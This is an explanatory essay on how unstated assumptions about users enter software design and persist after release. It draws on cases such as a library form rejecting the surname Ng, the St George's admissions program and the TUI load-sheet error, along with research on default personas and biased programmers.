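# Implicit Bias Built into Software at the Design Stage, and Why It Persists After Release

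## What does it mean for software to carry an implicit bias?

Software carries an implicit bias when an unstated assumption in it systematically and unfairly disadvantages some people, whether or not anyone intended it. The assumption is usually about something mundane, such as how long a name is, what language a household speaks, how many parents a child has, or how bright the room will be. Programmers have to decide such things in advance, and they decide many of them without noticing that they are guessing about people.

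Suppose a town library wants residents to register for a card online. The team building the form starts with a data model (or schema), which defines what the system records about each person and which values each field may hold. The surname field holds text and is required. Early testers type "x" or "aa" to get past the page, so a developer adds a validation rule, a check the program runs before saving anything, that requires surnames to have at least three letters. The form also has defaults, values that apply when the person supplies none, such as a country already filled in. Everyone on the team registers without trouble. The library then releases the form, making this version available to the public, and it rejects a resident's two-letter surname, Ng, with the message "Please enter a valid surname."

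She can pad her name, which means her card will not match her identity papers, or she can go without a card. Nobody at the library decided to exclude her. The developer wanted to block junk entries, and the rule does catch some of them. But it is a good rule only if every real surname has at least three letters. That assumption is false, and the library's documents never mention it, although the code depends on it.

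### Why the harm must be both systematic and unfair

Discussions of such cases usually start with *Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, credits them as the first to address bias in computer systems explicitly. They define biased systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups" in favour of others. A system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

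Neither condition is enough alone. A server fault that loses one library application in ten thousand, at random, is hard on whoever sent it, but it puts no group behind any other. And plenty of software sorts people with perfect regularity and wrongs nobody. The philosopher Catherine Stinson has a neat pair of cases. While supervising a university exam, as Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, recounts, she sat in the hall for the last stretch of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with surnames in Z were Asian. The desks and the lighting were as good as in the other halls, so the sorting cost them nothing. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards also used alphabetical order, this time to assign children to online classrooms. The boards were late in hiring teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet waited an extra two weeks to start. Most of the children with surnames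 in Z were Chinese-Canadian. The ordering rule was the same in both cases, but in Toronto it rationed something. (The skew in names is large. In US census data from 2000, Stinson found that 6.8% of people identifying as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people.)

Whether a program is unfair can't be determined from its code alone, because it depends on which grounds are reasonable for the task, and people will disagree about that. The definition concerns only what happens to people, not what anyone intended. Statisticians and many philosophers also use "bias" neutrally, for any systematic deviation from some standard, so a bias in this sense can be harmless. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) mostly uses the word this way.

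### Where the bias comes from

Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) sorted biases by origin. Preexisting bias exists before the system, in society at large or in the individuals who shape the design, and it mostly enters without conscious effort, according to the summary by Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*. One of Friedman and Nissenbaum's examples is educational software that appeals more to boys than to girls because the surrounding culture has ideas about who uses computers. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from forcing human matters into formal terms. A small screen, for instance, shows only some of the available options at once, which favours those that come up first. Emergent bias appears in use, typically some time after the design is finished, because knowledge or values have changed or because the real users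 differ from the expected ones. For example, a machine with written instructions puts users at a disadvantage if it is installed in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

These categories can overlap. Stinson's example is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car rides and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so the app favoured their roads. One could call that preexisting bias, since the inequality was already there, or technical, since the app needed certain phones, or emergent, since the designers expected a different set of users. The library form is also hard to classify. If the developer absorbed a local idea of what a normal name looks like, its bias is preexisting. If a town with no two-letter surnames used the form for years before a neighbouring town adopted it with its code unchanged,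 the bias is emergent.

The categories therefore work better as a list of places to look for bias than as a way to classify cases. They are still used that way after thirty years, and *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) begins from them. Simon and colleagues relay a complaint that research on fairness in machine learning looks mostly at preexisting bias and neglects technical and emergent bias.

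### Two meanings of "implicit"

Psychologists apply the term "implicit bias" to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers but distrusts feedback from female colleagues and hires men over equally qualified women. The best-known test for such a pattern is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which a person sorts words such as "Michelle" or "Business" to the left or right as fast as possible. In some rounds, "female" shares a side with "family" and "male" with "career"; in others, the pairings are swapped. The score compares speed and errors between the two arrangements, and most people do better when the pairings fit the stereotype. Researchers disagree about how well these scores predict behavior outside the test.

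An early definition, from 1995, described implicit attitudes as ones that people cannot identify, or cannot identify accurately, through introspection. Later findings have challenged the idea that people are unaware of their implicit biases, so it is safer to define a person's implicit bias as an association or default that shapes their judgement without their deciding on it.

When applied to software, "implicit" means unstated and does not imply that the software has a mind. *HiddenLens* (2026), a study of software requirements (the sentences that say what a program must do), distinguishes hidden assumptions from ambiguity and vagueness. Suppose a requirement reads "The form shall record the member's surname." If "surname" could mean a birth name or a married name, the sentence is ambiguous. If it asked for surnames "of reasonable length", it would be vague. A reader could query the wording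 in both cases, but a hidden assumption, such as that every member has a surname, is absent from the text. It usually isn't written down elsewhere either. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) points out that there is no record of designers' judgement calls apart from documentation, and that clients can hold values so deeply embedded in their culture that they are unaware of them.

A program can therefore carry an unstated assumption even if none of its designers has an unconscious bias. The library's developer may have copied the three-letter rule from an older form. She may have no associations with Chinese names and may never have considered them. In Toronto, the harm came from alphabetical order combined with slow hiring, neither of which required a stereotype. Conversely, a developer with a strong bias may spend a career on software that the bias has no way to affect. Stinson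 recommends asking separately where in a system a bias sits and who, if anyone, is responsible for it, because knowing that "the coders had pure intentions" tells us little about whether their model is biased.

### Rules written by hand and behaviour learned from data

A person wrote the library's rule by hand, and another person can find it and read it. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), written after an official inquiry, describes a much more consequential set of hand-written rules at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing which applicants to interview, and the school also hoped it would make the choices more consistent. Franglen analysed how the selectors chose and kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings.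 By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form had no question about race, so the program derived it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias.

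Franglen did by hand roughly what machine learning does automatically. In machine learning, a programmer supplies past cases with known answers (the training data) and a procedure that finds patterns in them. The result is a model, which scores new cases. The programmer writes the procedure but not the patterns, so there may be no offending rule for anyone to find.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), illustrates implicit bias in software with a toy program that labels people as good or bad with computers. For each new person, the program finds the five people in its training data who are closest in age and assigns the label most of them have. If most of the older people in the data are labeled "bad", an older newcomer will be too. The code only compares ages and counts labels, but it produces the same results as if it stated that elderly people are bad with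 computers. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit".

She then argues that human bias can have the same structure. One colleague helps elderly Jan join a video call because he believes that old people are bad with computers. Another also helps, but cannot explain why, and says she believes the elderly are as good with computers as anyone else. The second colleague may have an unconscious belief to the contrary, or she may have no such belief at any level, and her mind may only compare Jan with people she has met before, much as the toy program does. In that case, her mind does not store the stereotype as a separate item, and there is nothing for argument to correct. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) develops this into a general view on which a bias is whatever leads someone from "she is a woman" to "she is unsuited to mathematics", whether that is an avowed belief, an unconscious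 association or a learning algorithm.

Deleting age from the toy program's data may change very little, because the program can instead use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. Johnson's example is trust in Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65. In real lending software, the familiar proxy is the postal code, which often tracks race in the United States.

Stinson objects that Johnson considers only biased datasets, and so sidesteps the question of whether an algorithm itself can be biased. There is good evidence that it can. The standard method k-means divides data points into a chosen number of clusters so as to minimise the total distance between the points and the centres of their clusters. Suppose the data are accurate and contain one large, spread-out group and one small group some way off, and the programmer asks for two clusters. Both centres can end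 up inside the large group, because that makes the total smallest, and the method in effect treats the small group as outliers. Ghadiri and colleagues, who give this example, changed the quantity to be minimised, and each group then got its own centre.

The objection limits Johnson's argument without refuting it. Biases in people and programs can share a structure, but learning from a skewed world is only one way for software to become biased, and the library form involved no learning. Her argument also shows that human minds could work like the toy program, but leaves open how often they do. Johnson acknowledges that the comparison could fail, for instance if human biases depend essentially on feelings that machines lack. Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cautions that applying a test like the IAT to algorithms uncritically can mislead, because human cognition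 and algorithms differ.

### Choices that enter both kinds of program

Whether people write a program's rules or a procedure learns them, someone first decides what the program should predict or match. At St George's the target was agreement with the existing panel, which guaranteed that the program would reproduce the panel's preferences. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a learned model that a university uses to predict "student success". If success means first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, then using the predictions to decide admissions or financial aid may hurt those students in a way that predicting second-year grades would not. The same code may help them if the university uses it to decide who gets extra support.

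Somebody also decides whom to test the program on. Suppose two in every hundred of the library's residents have a two-letter surname. The form then works for 98% of residents but fails for everyone named Ng, Li or Wu. Even if the team had tested it on ten residents picked at random, there would still have been about an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) that none of them had such a name.

A threshold is the score above which a system reports a match or takes an action, such as a predicted risk of 0.7 in a learned model. The library's three-letter minimum is a similar cut-off that uses length as a proxy for whether a name is genuine. A false positive is a case that the system wrongly flags, here a real surname treated as junk. A false negative is a case that it wrongly misses, such as "asdf", which passes. Lowering the minimum to two letters would admit Ng's surname but also "aa". No minimum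 prevents both kinds of error, because some junk is longer than some names, so whoever sets the minimum also decides who is affected by the mistakes.

An audit tests a system's outputs to compare how it treats different groups. The auditor does not need to see the code, which matters most when the code contains no rule to find. For the library, an auditor could submit 200 genuine surnames from each of two communities and count the rejections. If the form rejects none from one community and 14 from the other, the false positive rates are 0% and 7%, a difference hidden by the pooled rate of 3.5%.

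An auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, and at St George's no one had that information for the applicants. The Commission for Racial Equality, which ran the inquiry, recommended adding a question on racial origin to the application form. Without it, a school could count its minority students but could not tell how many minority candidates had applied. St George's looked better than most schools by its share of minority students, since 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

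## How does an assumption about users become part of a program?

An assumption about users usually enters a program in stages, long before an audit can show that the program treats two groups differently. It passes through several documents and pieces of code, and most of the people who handle it don't realize they are building in an assumption. The library's registration form, for example, could also assume that everybody has a first name and a surname. It would then fail a resident called Sutrisno, who comes from Java and, like many Indonesians, has only one name.

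### From a mental picture to a line of code

Before a team writes anything down, its members already have a user in mind. If no one has specified a user, they picture a default user, in this example a woman with a name like Sarah Collins. The team has not decided anything yet, and nobody can inspect the assumption that everyone has a surname, because it exists only in people's heads. But it is also easy to correct at this stage. If asked whether everyone has a surname, any of the developers would probably think of an exception within a minute.

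The team then writes a persona, a fictional user who guides the design. Sarah Collins is 34, has two small children and wants to borrow picture books without queuing. The team also writes a user story, one sentence on what someone wants from the software and why: "As a resident, I want to enter my first name and surname so that I can get a library card." The whole team, and perhaps the head librarian, will see both and may argue about whether Sarah would rather register on her phone. Nobody questions the assumption that a resident has a first name and a surname, because it is true of Sarah.

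Strictly speaking, the mistake occurs when the analysts write the requirement: "The system shall record the member's first name and surname." What was true of Sarah now applies to every member, and the library approves it as part of what it is buying. Someone who reads only the requirement can't tell that it was based on one invented person. Westrup, in *Constituting Users in Requirements Techniques*, argues that techniques such as requirements analysis help to create the category of "user" rather than simply finding it ready-made. This fits the library's case, since the town's residents exist independently of the analysts, but the analysts' document created "the member", who always has two names.

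Researchers seem to pay this step little attention. De Souza Santos, Freire and Fronchetti (2024), in *Software Fairness Debt*, reviewed 39 studies from leading software engineering journals and conferences and sorted the causes of unfairness they discuss. Fourteen dealt with bias in design, ten with bias in training data and only three with bias in requirements. (These are counts of papers, so they measure researchers' interest and not how often each fault occurs.)

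A developer then builds the data model, creating a table with the columns `first_name` and `surname` and marking the second `NOT NULL`, so the database rejects any record without a surname. The assumption that everyone has a surname, until now a sentence anyone could reword, has become a database rule that only the developers and whoever maintains the database are likely to read. Other programs, such as those that print cards and overdue letters, soon depend on the two columns.

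A team can also have to design around an assumption it has rejected. A team at the UK's Department for Education knew that many names don't split neatly in two, and would have preferred to ask for a full name in one field. But their service had to look people up in the database of qualified teachers, which uses first names and last names.

The validation rule is a single line of code that requires at least three characters and allows only letters. Users see only the error message, which implies that the mistake is theirs. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, warns that people without a family name will type "." or "Mr." to get past a form that requires one. The library's rule blocks the full stop, so Sutrisno enters his name twice and becomes Sutrisno Sutrisno. If the head librarian later asks whether compulsory surnames cause any trouble, a developer can query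 the database and report that 100% of members have one. That figure appears to support the assumption that everyone has a surname, but it is a result of the form requiring one.

Suppose a library imports its old card index into a database that requires a surname, but 200 of the cards don't have one. The developer sets the default surname to "Unknown" so that the import succeeds. Unlike a validation rule, which at least shows someone an error message, the default gives no sign of the problem. It will come to light only if one of the 200 people gets a letter that begins "Dear Mr Unknown" and complains.

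The last step is the test data, the made-up records that developers use to check the program. They invent fifty members, all with names much like Sarah's, and all fifty pass. Five hundred more like them would pass too, because the same assumption about names shaped both the rule and the tests. Testers also usually check a program against its requirements, and the requirement already mentions a surname. De Souza Santos and colleagues use the term "testing bias" for unfair behaviour that gets through because nobody designed a test to look for it. Anyone on the team who later doubts the surname rule has to argue against the result "all tests pass".

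Real projects are less orderly than this. A small team may go straight from the picture to the table, or copy the table from an earlier project, and so skip the stages at which an outsider could have objected. The picture can also change during a project. *Of robots and humans* (Fischer, Östlund and Peine, 2020) draws on 19 visits an observer made over six months to two robot laboratories at a European technical institute. The engineers' ideas about users took shape during everyday work on the robots, even in the laboratory where users were not an explicit concern. Two laboratories are a weak basis for generalising, but the library's developers could plausibly have pictured Sarah afresh when they wrote the validation rule, and again when they made up the test members.

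### A customer table, field by field

The library's member table has six fields, and most shops could use it as a customer table. A competent but busy developer might write any of its constraints.

| Field | Constraint | Assumption behind it | Who fails it | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Required; one word of 2–20 letters | The name that comes first is the given name, and it is a single word | Rose Marie; anyone with a one-letter name; a Chinese resident who writes the family name first and gets letters addressed to it | One box for the full name, and an optional one for what to call the person |
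| Surname | Required; at least three letters, A–Z only | Everyone has a family name, and it contains no punctuation or accents | Ng; O'Neill; Muñoz; Sutrisno | Optional; accept any characters, and query an odd entry without blocking it |
| Title | Required; Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms | Everyone uses one of four titles | A vicar; a doctor; anyone who uses no title; a woman who would rather not reveal whether she is married | Do not ask, or provide an optional text box |
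| Gender | Required; M or F; no later changes | The library needs to know, two values cover everyone, and the answer is permanent | Someone whose passport shows X; someone whose recorded gender has changed | Do not ask unless the service depends on it; if it does, explain why and allow updates |
| Address | Required; house number, street and postcode | Everyone has one fixed home with a number | People in hostels or on boats; people whose house has only a name; a child who lives with each parent in turn | Free lines of text, and the option to collect post at the desk |
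| Date of birth | Required; full date; year from a list that starts at 1920 | Everyone knows the exact day, and nobody is very old | A refugee whose papers give only a year; a resident born in 1919 | Accept a year alone, or ask only whether the person is under 16 |

Published advice on names agrees about the problem but partly disagrees about the remedy. W3C tells designers to ask first whether they need separate fields, since it is simpler to take the full name as the person gives it. *Ask users for Names*, a page of the GOV.UK Design System (the British government's guidance for building online services), also says that a single field suits the widest range of names, but adds that a program can then no longer pick out the parts reliably. The library, for example, could not rely on its program to extract "Sarah" for a letter beginning "Dear Sarah". W3C suggests asking separately how people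 would like to be addressed, which also suits Thais, who commonly go by a nickname unrelated to their formal name.

The American counterpart, the U.S. Web Design System's *Create a user profile*, recommends several name fields because agencies often use names to check identity and need them in a consistent form. To compensate, it says each field should accept 1 to 128 characters, and designers should consider asking users to confirm a very short or empty entry. That would deal with the library's original problem quite well, because the form would ask for confirmation of both "Ng" and "aa", and a user named Ng could confirm the name and continue.

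Some limits are easy to miss. W3C points out that a four-character Japanese name is likely to need 12 bytes of storage in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the web. A developer who tests only with unaccented English letters, which take one byte each, could reserve four bytes for a four-character name and never notice the problem. The month-and-year question in Bath and North East Somerset Council's sample code has a different kind of hidden limit, as it doesn't accept years after 2016. That was presumably sensible when the code was written, but anyone who copied it into a registration form today would exclude every child born after 2016.

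GOV.UK advises services not to ask users for their titles. The question makes extra work for people, may reveal their gender and marital status, and requires designers to predict every title their users might have. A service that has to ask should offer an optional text box, not a list. New Zealand's government likewise tells designers, in *Gender-inclusive language* on Digital.govt.nz, not to ask for titles unless absolutely necessary. Another GOV.UK page, *Ask users for Gender or sex*, adds that a service should never use a title to guess someone's gender. People of any gender can use Dr, Rev or Major, and people can change their title by deed poll.

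The gender field differs from the others because governments have taken positions on it. South Gloucestershire Council's *Gender or sex* tells designers to ask only if they cannot provide the service otherwise, and to ask for "sex" where they need biological data and "gender" in all other cases. In the United States, the page on sex in the U.S. Web Design System's *Create a user profile* changed in February 2025, following an executive order the month before. Federal designers may now offer only "Male" and "Female", with no X and no "prefer not to answer", and the page on gender identity is gone. British guidance may change as well. In *Government Digital Service*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Murray (2025) says that officials will review it following a Supreme Court ruling.

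The American rule isn't an implicit bias in the sense used here, because its source is public and anyone can dispute it. It becomes implicit when a developer copies the two buttons into a shop's sign-up form without mentioning the executive order. According to the same page, some states have different policies, which their identity documents may reflect. A program that compares the form with those documents can therefore reject people who answered truthfully on both.

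Many of the problems in the table arise because the form has required fields. If the title, gender and surname fields were optional, most of the people in the fourth column could register without inventing anything. The library would lose some information, though Sutrisno's invented surname gave it none. The developer would also have to write letters that work without these details.

### How a title became a weight

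On 21 July 2020, a TUI Boeing 737 left Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca with 187 passengers, weighing 1,244 kg more than its paperwork stated. AAIB (2021), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, traces the error to the passenger title "Miss".

The airline's system gave each passenger a standard weight, 69 kg for a woman and 35 kg for a child. The total went onto the load sheet, the document from which the pilots work out engine thrust and take-off speeds. To choose between the two weights, the system needed to know whether a passenger was an adult, and it took this from the title. Miss meant a child, and a child meant 35 kg. In the country where the programmers worked, the investigators explain, Miss is the title for a girl and Ms the title for a woman. In Britain many grown women use Miss, and the system checked in 38 women on this flight as children. (Thirty-eight errors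 of 34 kg each would come to 1,292 kg, which is 48 kg more than the official figure. The investigators do not explain the difference.)

The mistake was to link the title Miss to the standard weight for a child. The weight, 35 kg, was correct for a child, but a woman could also correctly enter Miss. The people who prepared the upgrade never discussed this link, even when they went over the titles used in different markets at training meetings in London in February 2020. Users tried out the new system before its release and it worked as expected, but none of their test scenarios covered titles.

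The fault appeared on the first flight after the upgrade. On 10 July a dispatcher and a manager noticed that the load sheet listed a woman as a child, and a check found two more such errors. Staff then went through upcoming bookings by hand and changed Miss to Ms for every adult. On 17 July the programmers automated this change, but only for passengers who had not yet checked in. The staff making the changes by hand did not work weekends, and online check-in for the Tuesday flight opened early on Monday 20 July. That day a programmer was also modifying the automatic fix, which may have stopped it from working. All these measures changed the women's titles but kept the rule that counted anyone titled Miss as a child. Asking directly whether each traveller was an adult or a child would have made the rule unnecessary.

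The pilots also had a chance to catch the error. Their flight plan predicted 29 children, but the load sheet showed 65 and a take-off weight 1,606 kg below the plan. The commander thought the number of children was high but plausible, since passengers had been cancelling and changing trips at short notice before the pandemic grounded the fleet. If anyone had identified the error, the airline's rules would have called for a new load sheet, because the error was far above the 500 kg threshold. But 65 children is not absurd for a July flight to Majorca, and the load sheet didn't show that the system had worked out the number from passengers' titles.

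The error had little physical effect. The pilots had assumed a light tailwind, but the air was calm, so the thrust they set was slightly more than the aircraft's true weight required. The AAIB concluded that the error had not compromised safety. The case is also a doubtful example of bias as defined here, because the rule misclassified only women but any small risk it created fell on everyone aboard. It is still useful evidence of how an assumption enters a program, because investigators documented an unstated local convention passing from programmers, through acceptance tests, into a number that pilots relied on.

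### Writing the user into the machine

Sociologists of technology have had names for parts of this process since the early 1990s. Steve Woolgar studied usability trials of a new microcomputer and found, as Fischer and colleagues summarise it, that the company organised the trials so that users would behave "correctly", meaning as the designers expected. He said that the machine configures the user, because its design makes some ways of using it more likely than others. The library's form does this to Sutrisno. He has one name but enters two, and the next form will be easier for him because he has learned what forms require. However, Woolgar's account makes designers look rather powerful. *Reconfiguring the user*, a reply based on observation of projects that involved users throughout, argues that designers are themselves configured by their own organisations and by users. The reply fits the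 Department for Education's team better than Woolgar's account does, because the team inherited its database.

Designers imagine people with particular tastes, skills and motives, and build that prediction into the object. Madeleine Akrich calls the result a "script" in a passage that *Notes on "The De-scription of Technical Objects"* reproduces. Like a film script, it assigns roles to people and things. In TUI's system, the title's role was to establish a passenger's age, and the pilots' role was to trust the total. Akrich also allows for users who refuse their roles, which helps to explain the airline staff who spent their evenings changing Miss to Ms. They had worked out the script and were entering the titles the system needed. Sutrisno did something similar when he doubled his name, but no one at the library knows he did it.

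Nelly Oudshoorn and her colleagues found that designers often treat their own preferences and skills as those of the users, which they called the "I-methodology", a term they took from Akrich. Rommes (2000) notes that designers learn explicit ways to find out about users, such as surveys and trials, but often still form their picture of the user unconsciously. At the library, this would explain why nobody questioned the surname field, because everyone on the team had a surname and had filled in such fields all their lives. TUI's programmers may have similarly assumed that users shared the customs of their own country, although the AAIB records nothing about what they were thinking.

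The main evidence for the I-methodology comes from case studies. In one, *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn interviewed the makers of an online community that opened in January 1994 and was meant for everybody. To make it accessible, the makers laid the system out like a city to avoid technical language, translated most of it into Dutch and put public terminals around Amsterdam, including one in an old people's home. But they also wanted to offer everything the Internet could do, so the main programmer joined about six software packages together, and the same keys did different things in different packages. He expected people to learn by exploring, as he had. When asked what users wanted, he laughed and said that the team had built the system because they thought the Internet was important. The manual's writer relied on his own experience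 and wrote for readers who had used a computer before. In an April 1994 survey, 9% of users were women.

It is hard to say how much of that 9% was due to the design. Most computer owners in the Netherlands were men, so a neutral system might also have attracted mostly men. Data from the public terminals, which were free to use, could have separated the two explanations, but nobody studied who used them. The designers had the impression that the typical user there was a man of about twenty. New Topia, another Dutch service, was commercial and ran through the television and the telephone line. It was also supposed to appeal to everyone, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Configuring the User as Everybody*. Its makers did little testing before the launch, and its users were mainly young single men. Akrich's account allows for people adapting a technology to their own purposes, but most other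 people simply didn't use New Topia.

The team in Amsterdam included women, so the result there can't be blamed on an all-male team. Marleen Stikker founded and led the project, partly because she had felt out of place on earlier networks full of "boys, mostly science students". The group that planned the city had four women and about fifteen men. Rommes and colleagues found that the women's presence brought no extra attention to female users, and that designers of both sexes shared a fascination with the technology.

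## Do the people who design software picture a default user?

Software designers do picture a default user when asked to imagine one. In *Characterizing the Default Persona During Design* (2025), Sim, Radka and colleagues found that 138 of 182 Americans with experience in software or product management imagined a man. Case studies such as the one of Amsterdam's Digital City could show this habit only in a handful of designers. It is much harder to show that the picture affects what people build, and the main experiment on whether biased programmers write biased programs found that most of the bias came from the data.

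### Who comes to mind

Each participant invented a user for one of four randomly assigned technologies: a smart watch that tracks health, a home security system with remote control of lights and doors, a social media platform, or glasses that overlay virtual content on the real world. The participant gave the user a first name and answered eight questions about them, such as what they did on an average day and what their love life was like. The researchers did not mention gender until the end. Two coders recorded the imagined user's gender from the pronouns in the answers and from a direct question, and they agreed every time. The researchers dropped anyone who admitted using ChatGPT or a similar system. A persona written by AI would have reflected the model's defaults instead of the participant's.

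They ran the task on three groups. Of 213 members of the public, 69% imagined a man and 29.6% a woman. Of 34 students on a professional master's programme that usually requires two years' work as a developer, 76.5% imagined a man. Of 182 people with software or product experience, 75.8% did. Two members of the public imagined someone who was neither a man nor a woman, but nobody in the two experienced groups did.

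One possible explanation is that men are keener on gadgets. The researchers had checked this beforehand by asking 62 women and 64 men which of 20 technologies they would like to own if money were no object. They had chosen the four technologies partly for their different patterns of interest. The last three columns of the table cover the 182 experienced participants.

| Technology | Women who wanted it | Men who wanted it | Participants who imagined a man | Women who imagined a woman | Men who imagined a woman |
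|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health watch | 79.0% | 79.7% | 75.6% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Home security | 79.0% | 78.1% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Social media | 66.1% | 50.0% | 57.4% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Virtual overlay glasses | 32.3% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 6.1% |

The result was starkest for home security, which women and men wanted about equally. Yet 87.5% of participants imagined a man using it, and only two of the 40 men in that group imagined a woman. For the glasses, participants imagined a man 83% of the time, but men made up 73% of the people who wanted a pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. For social media, the share of imagined users who were women did not differ significantly from women's share of the population.

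Overall, half of the experienced women imagined a woman, compared with 17.5% of the experienced men. Among the public, the figures were 44.2% and 13.5%. The two groups are hard to compare directly because women made up more than half of the public sample but less than a fifth of the experienced one. If each sample had been half women and half men, and each gender had answered at the same rates, about 29% of the public and 34% of the experienced participants would have imagined a woman. The stronger default among people in software is therefore probably due to the higher share of men among them. Their training and experience seem to have made little difference.

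Oudshoorn's I-methodology would predict that people were picturing themselves, and their answers partly fit this. The researchers had told them not to describe themselves or anyone they knew, but that rules out only the most literal version of the idea. The men's answers fit it well, as do some of the master's students' answers. Nearly half of these students were Asian, and they imagined a white user only about half the time, compared with roughly three-quarters in the other two groups. They also gave the user a degree 91% of the time. The women's answers fit less well. Only 20.8% of the women in the public sample imagined a woman using the security system, so they must have drawn partly on a common idea of who uses such things. Psychologists call a person who fits such an idea prototypical, meaning that this kind of person comes to mind first as an example of the category.

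The imagined users were also similar in education and age. Among the 182 experienced participants, 82.4% imagined someone with a college education and only 6% imagined anyone aged 50 or over. When participants listed three traits for their imagined user, they described 21 of the 138 imagined men as tech-savvy or something similar, but only one of the 44 imagined women.

All of these participants were in the United States, the researchers mainly measured gender, and nobody built a product. The task also exaggerates designers' assumptions because it calls for only one person. A designer who believes that 55% of users are men, and always picks the likelier gender, will imagine a man every time. The 87.5% figure therefore measures how often a man comes to mind first, not how often designers forget women altogether, since many might have imagined a woman if they had needed a second user. Picturing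 a woman also doesn't guarantee a fair design, since the library's team had Sarah Collins in mind and still shut out Ng.

### Do biased programmers write biased programs?

If a designer's picture of people shapes the software, programmers with fewer stereotypes should write fairer programs. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in *Biased Programmers?* (2020) with about 400 machine learning engineers. Roughly four in five were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from the biographical details in a job application. The programs made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people. The researchers had the true scores from an international survey of adult skills, so they could measure each prediction's error.

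They assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

- One group received training data that represented the population properly.
- The control group received a skewed sample, which Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), in the registered plan for *Biased Programmers?*, called a "dataset of convenience". It favoured people who fit the stereotype about who is good at maths, so a program that learned from it faithfully would underrate women.
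- A third group received the skewed sample and a reminder that it might be biased.
- A fourth received the skewed sample, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for skewed samples.

The researchers judged all the programs on a representative population and rewarded accuracy, so the programmers had a reason to notice the skew and correct it. They also ran an audit in which the programs scored pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

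Most of the bias in the predictions came from the training data. About two-thirds of the benefit of better data was direct, and the other third came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to rewards when their data were good, presumably because an extra hour achieved more. Klein's *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* (2020), a report on a talk by Cowgill, gives this as the reason that programmers mattered as well as data.

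Women, minority engineers and engineers with low scores on the IAT (here a version about gender and careers) did not write detectably less biased programs. But only about 5% of the engineers, some 20 people, were Black or Latino, too few to reveal a modest difference. The finding that the bias came mostly from the data also depends on how badly the researchers skewed the sample. With a milder skew, the data would have explained less of the bias and the engineers relatively more.

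Engineers from the same demographic group, and especially of the same gender, did tend to make the same mistakes. This matters to anyone who combines programs by averaging their predictions. If two programs' errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), averaging removes only a tenth of the variance, but with no correlation it removes half. Cowgill and colleagues found that averaging a man's program with a woman's improved the result by adding equally predictive but uncorrelated information. But averaging can't remove an error that every program makes, such as underrating women because the training data was biased against them.

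Men's programs were no more biased than women's, but the men's errors were more similar to one another. VentureBeat first reported this result under a headline about white men being the worst at reducing AI bias, and later corrected it.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less scattered, but did little to stop programs from erring in the same direction about women. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice, and that group's programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

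### What an IAT score can predict

The finding about IAT scores could mean that programmers' associations don't affect their programs, or that the test is poor at detecting whose associations will affect what they do. Psychologists have argued for more than fifteen years about how well the test predicts behavior, largely through meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

Anthony Greenwald, who invented the test, and three colleagues pooled 122 research reports in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009). IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and bodily reactions, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People's stated attitudes correlated more strongly, at 0.361. For attitudes to Black and white people, the IAT's figure was 0.236. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, who are critics of the test, did their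 own analysis of studies on race and ethnicity in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013). They found a correlation of 0.148 and concluded that the IAT gives little insight into who will discriminate against whom. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.148 means that someone in the top half of IAT scores has about a 55% chance of being in the top half for discrimination, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

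Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) attributed most of the gap to differences in which findings were included. The 2009 analysis had counted only correlations that its authors expected to be positive, while the critics had used a different rule. Greenwald and colleagues also argued that a small effect can matter a lot if it affects many people or recurs often. In software, one rule on one form can apply to every resident of a town, but the argument holds only if the developer's association influences that rule, and the correlations don't show whether it does.

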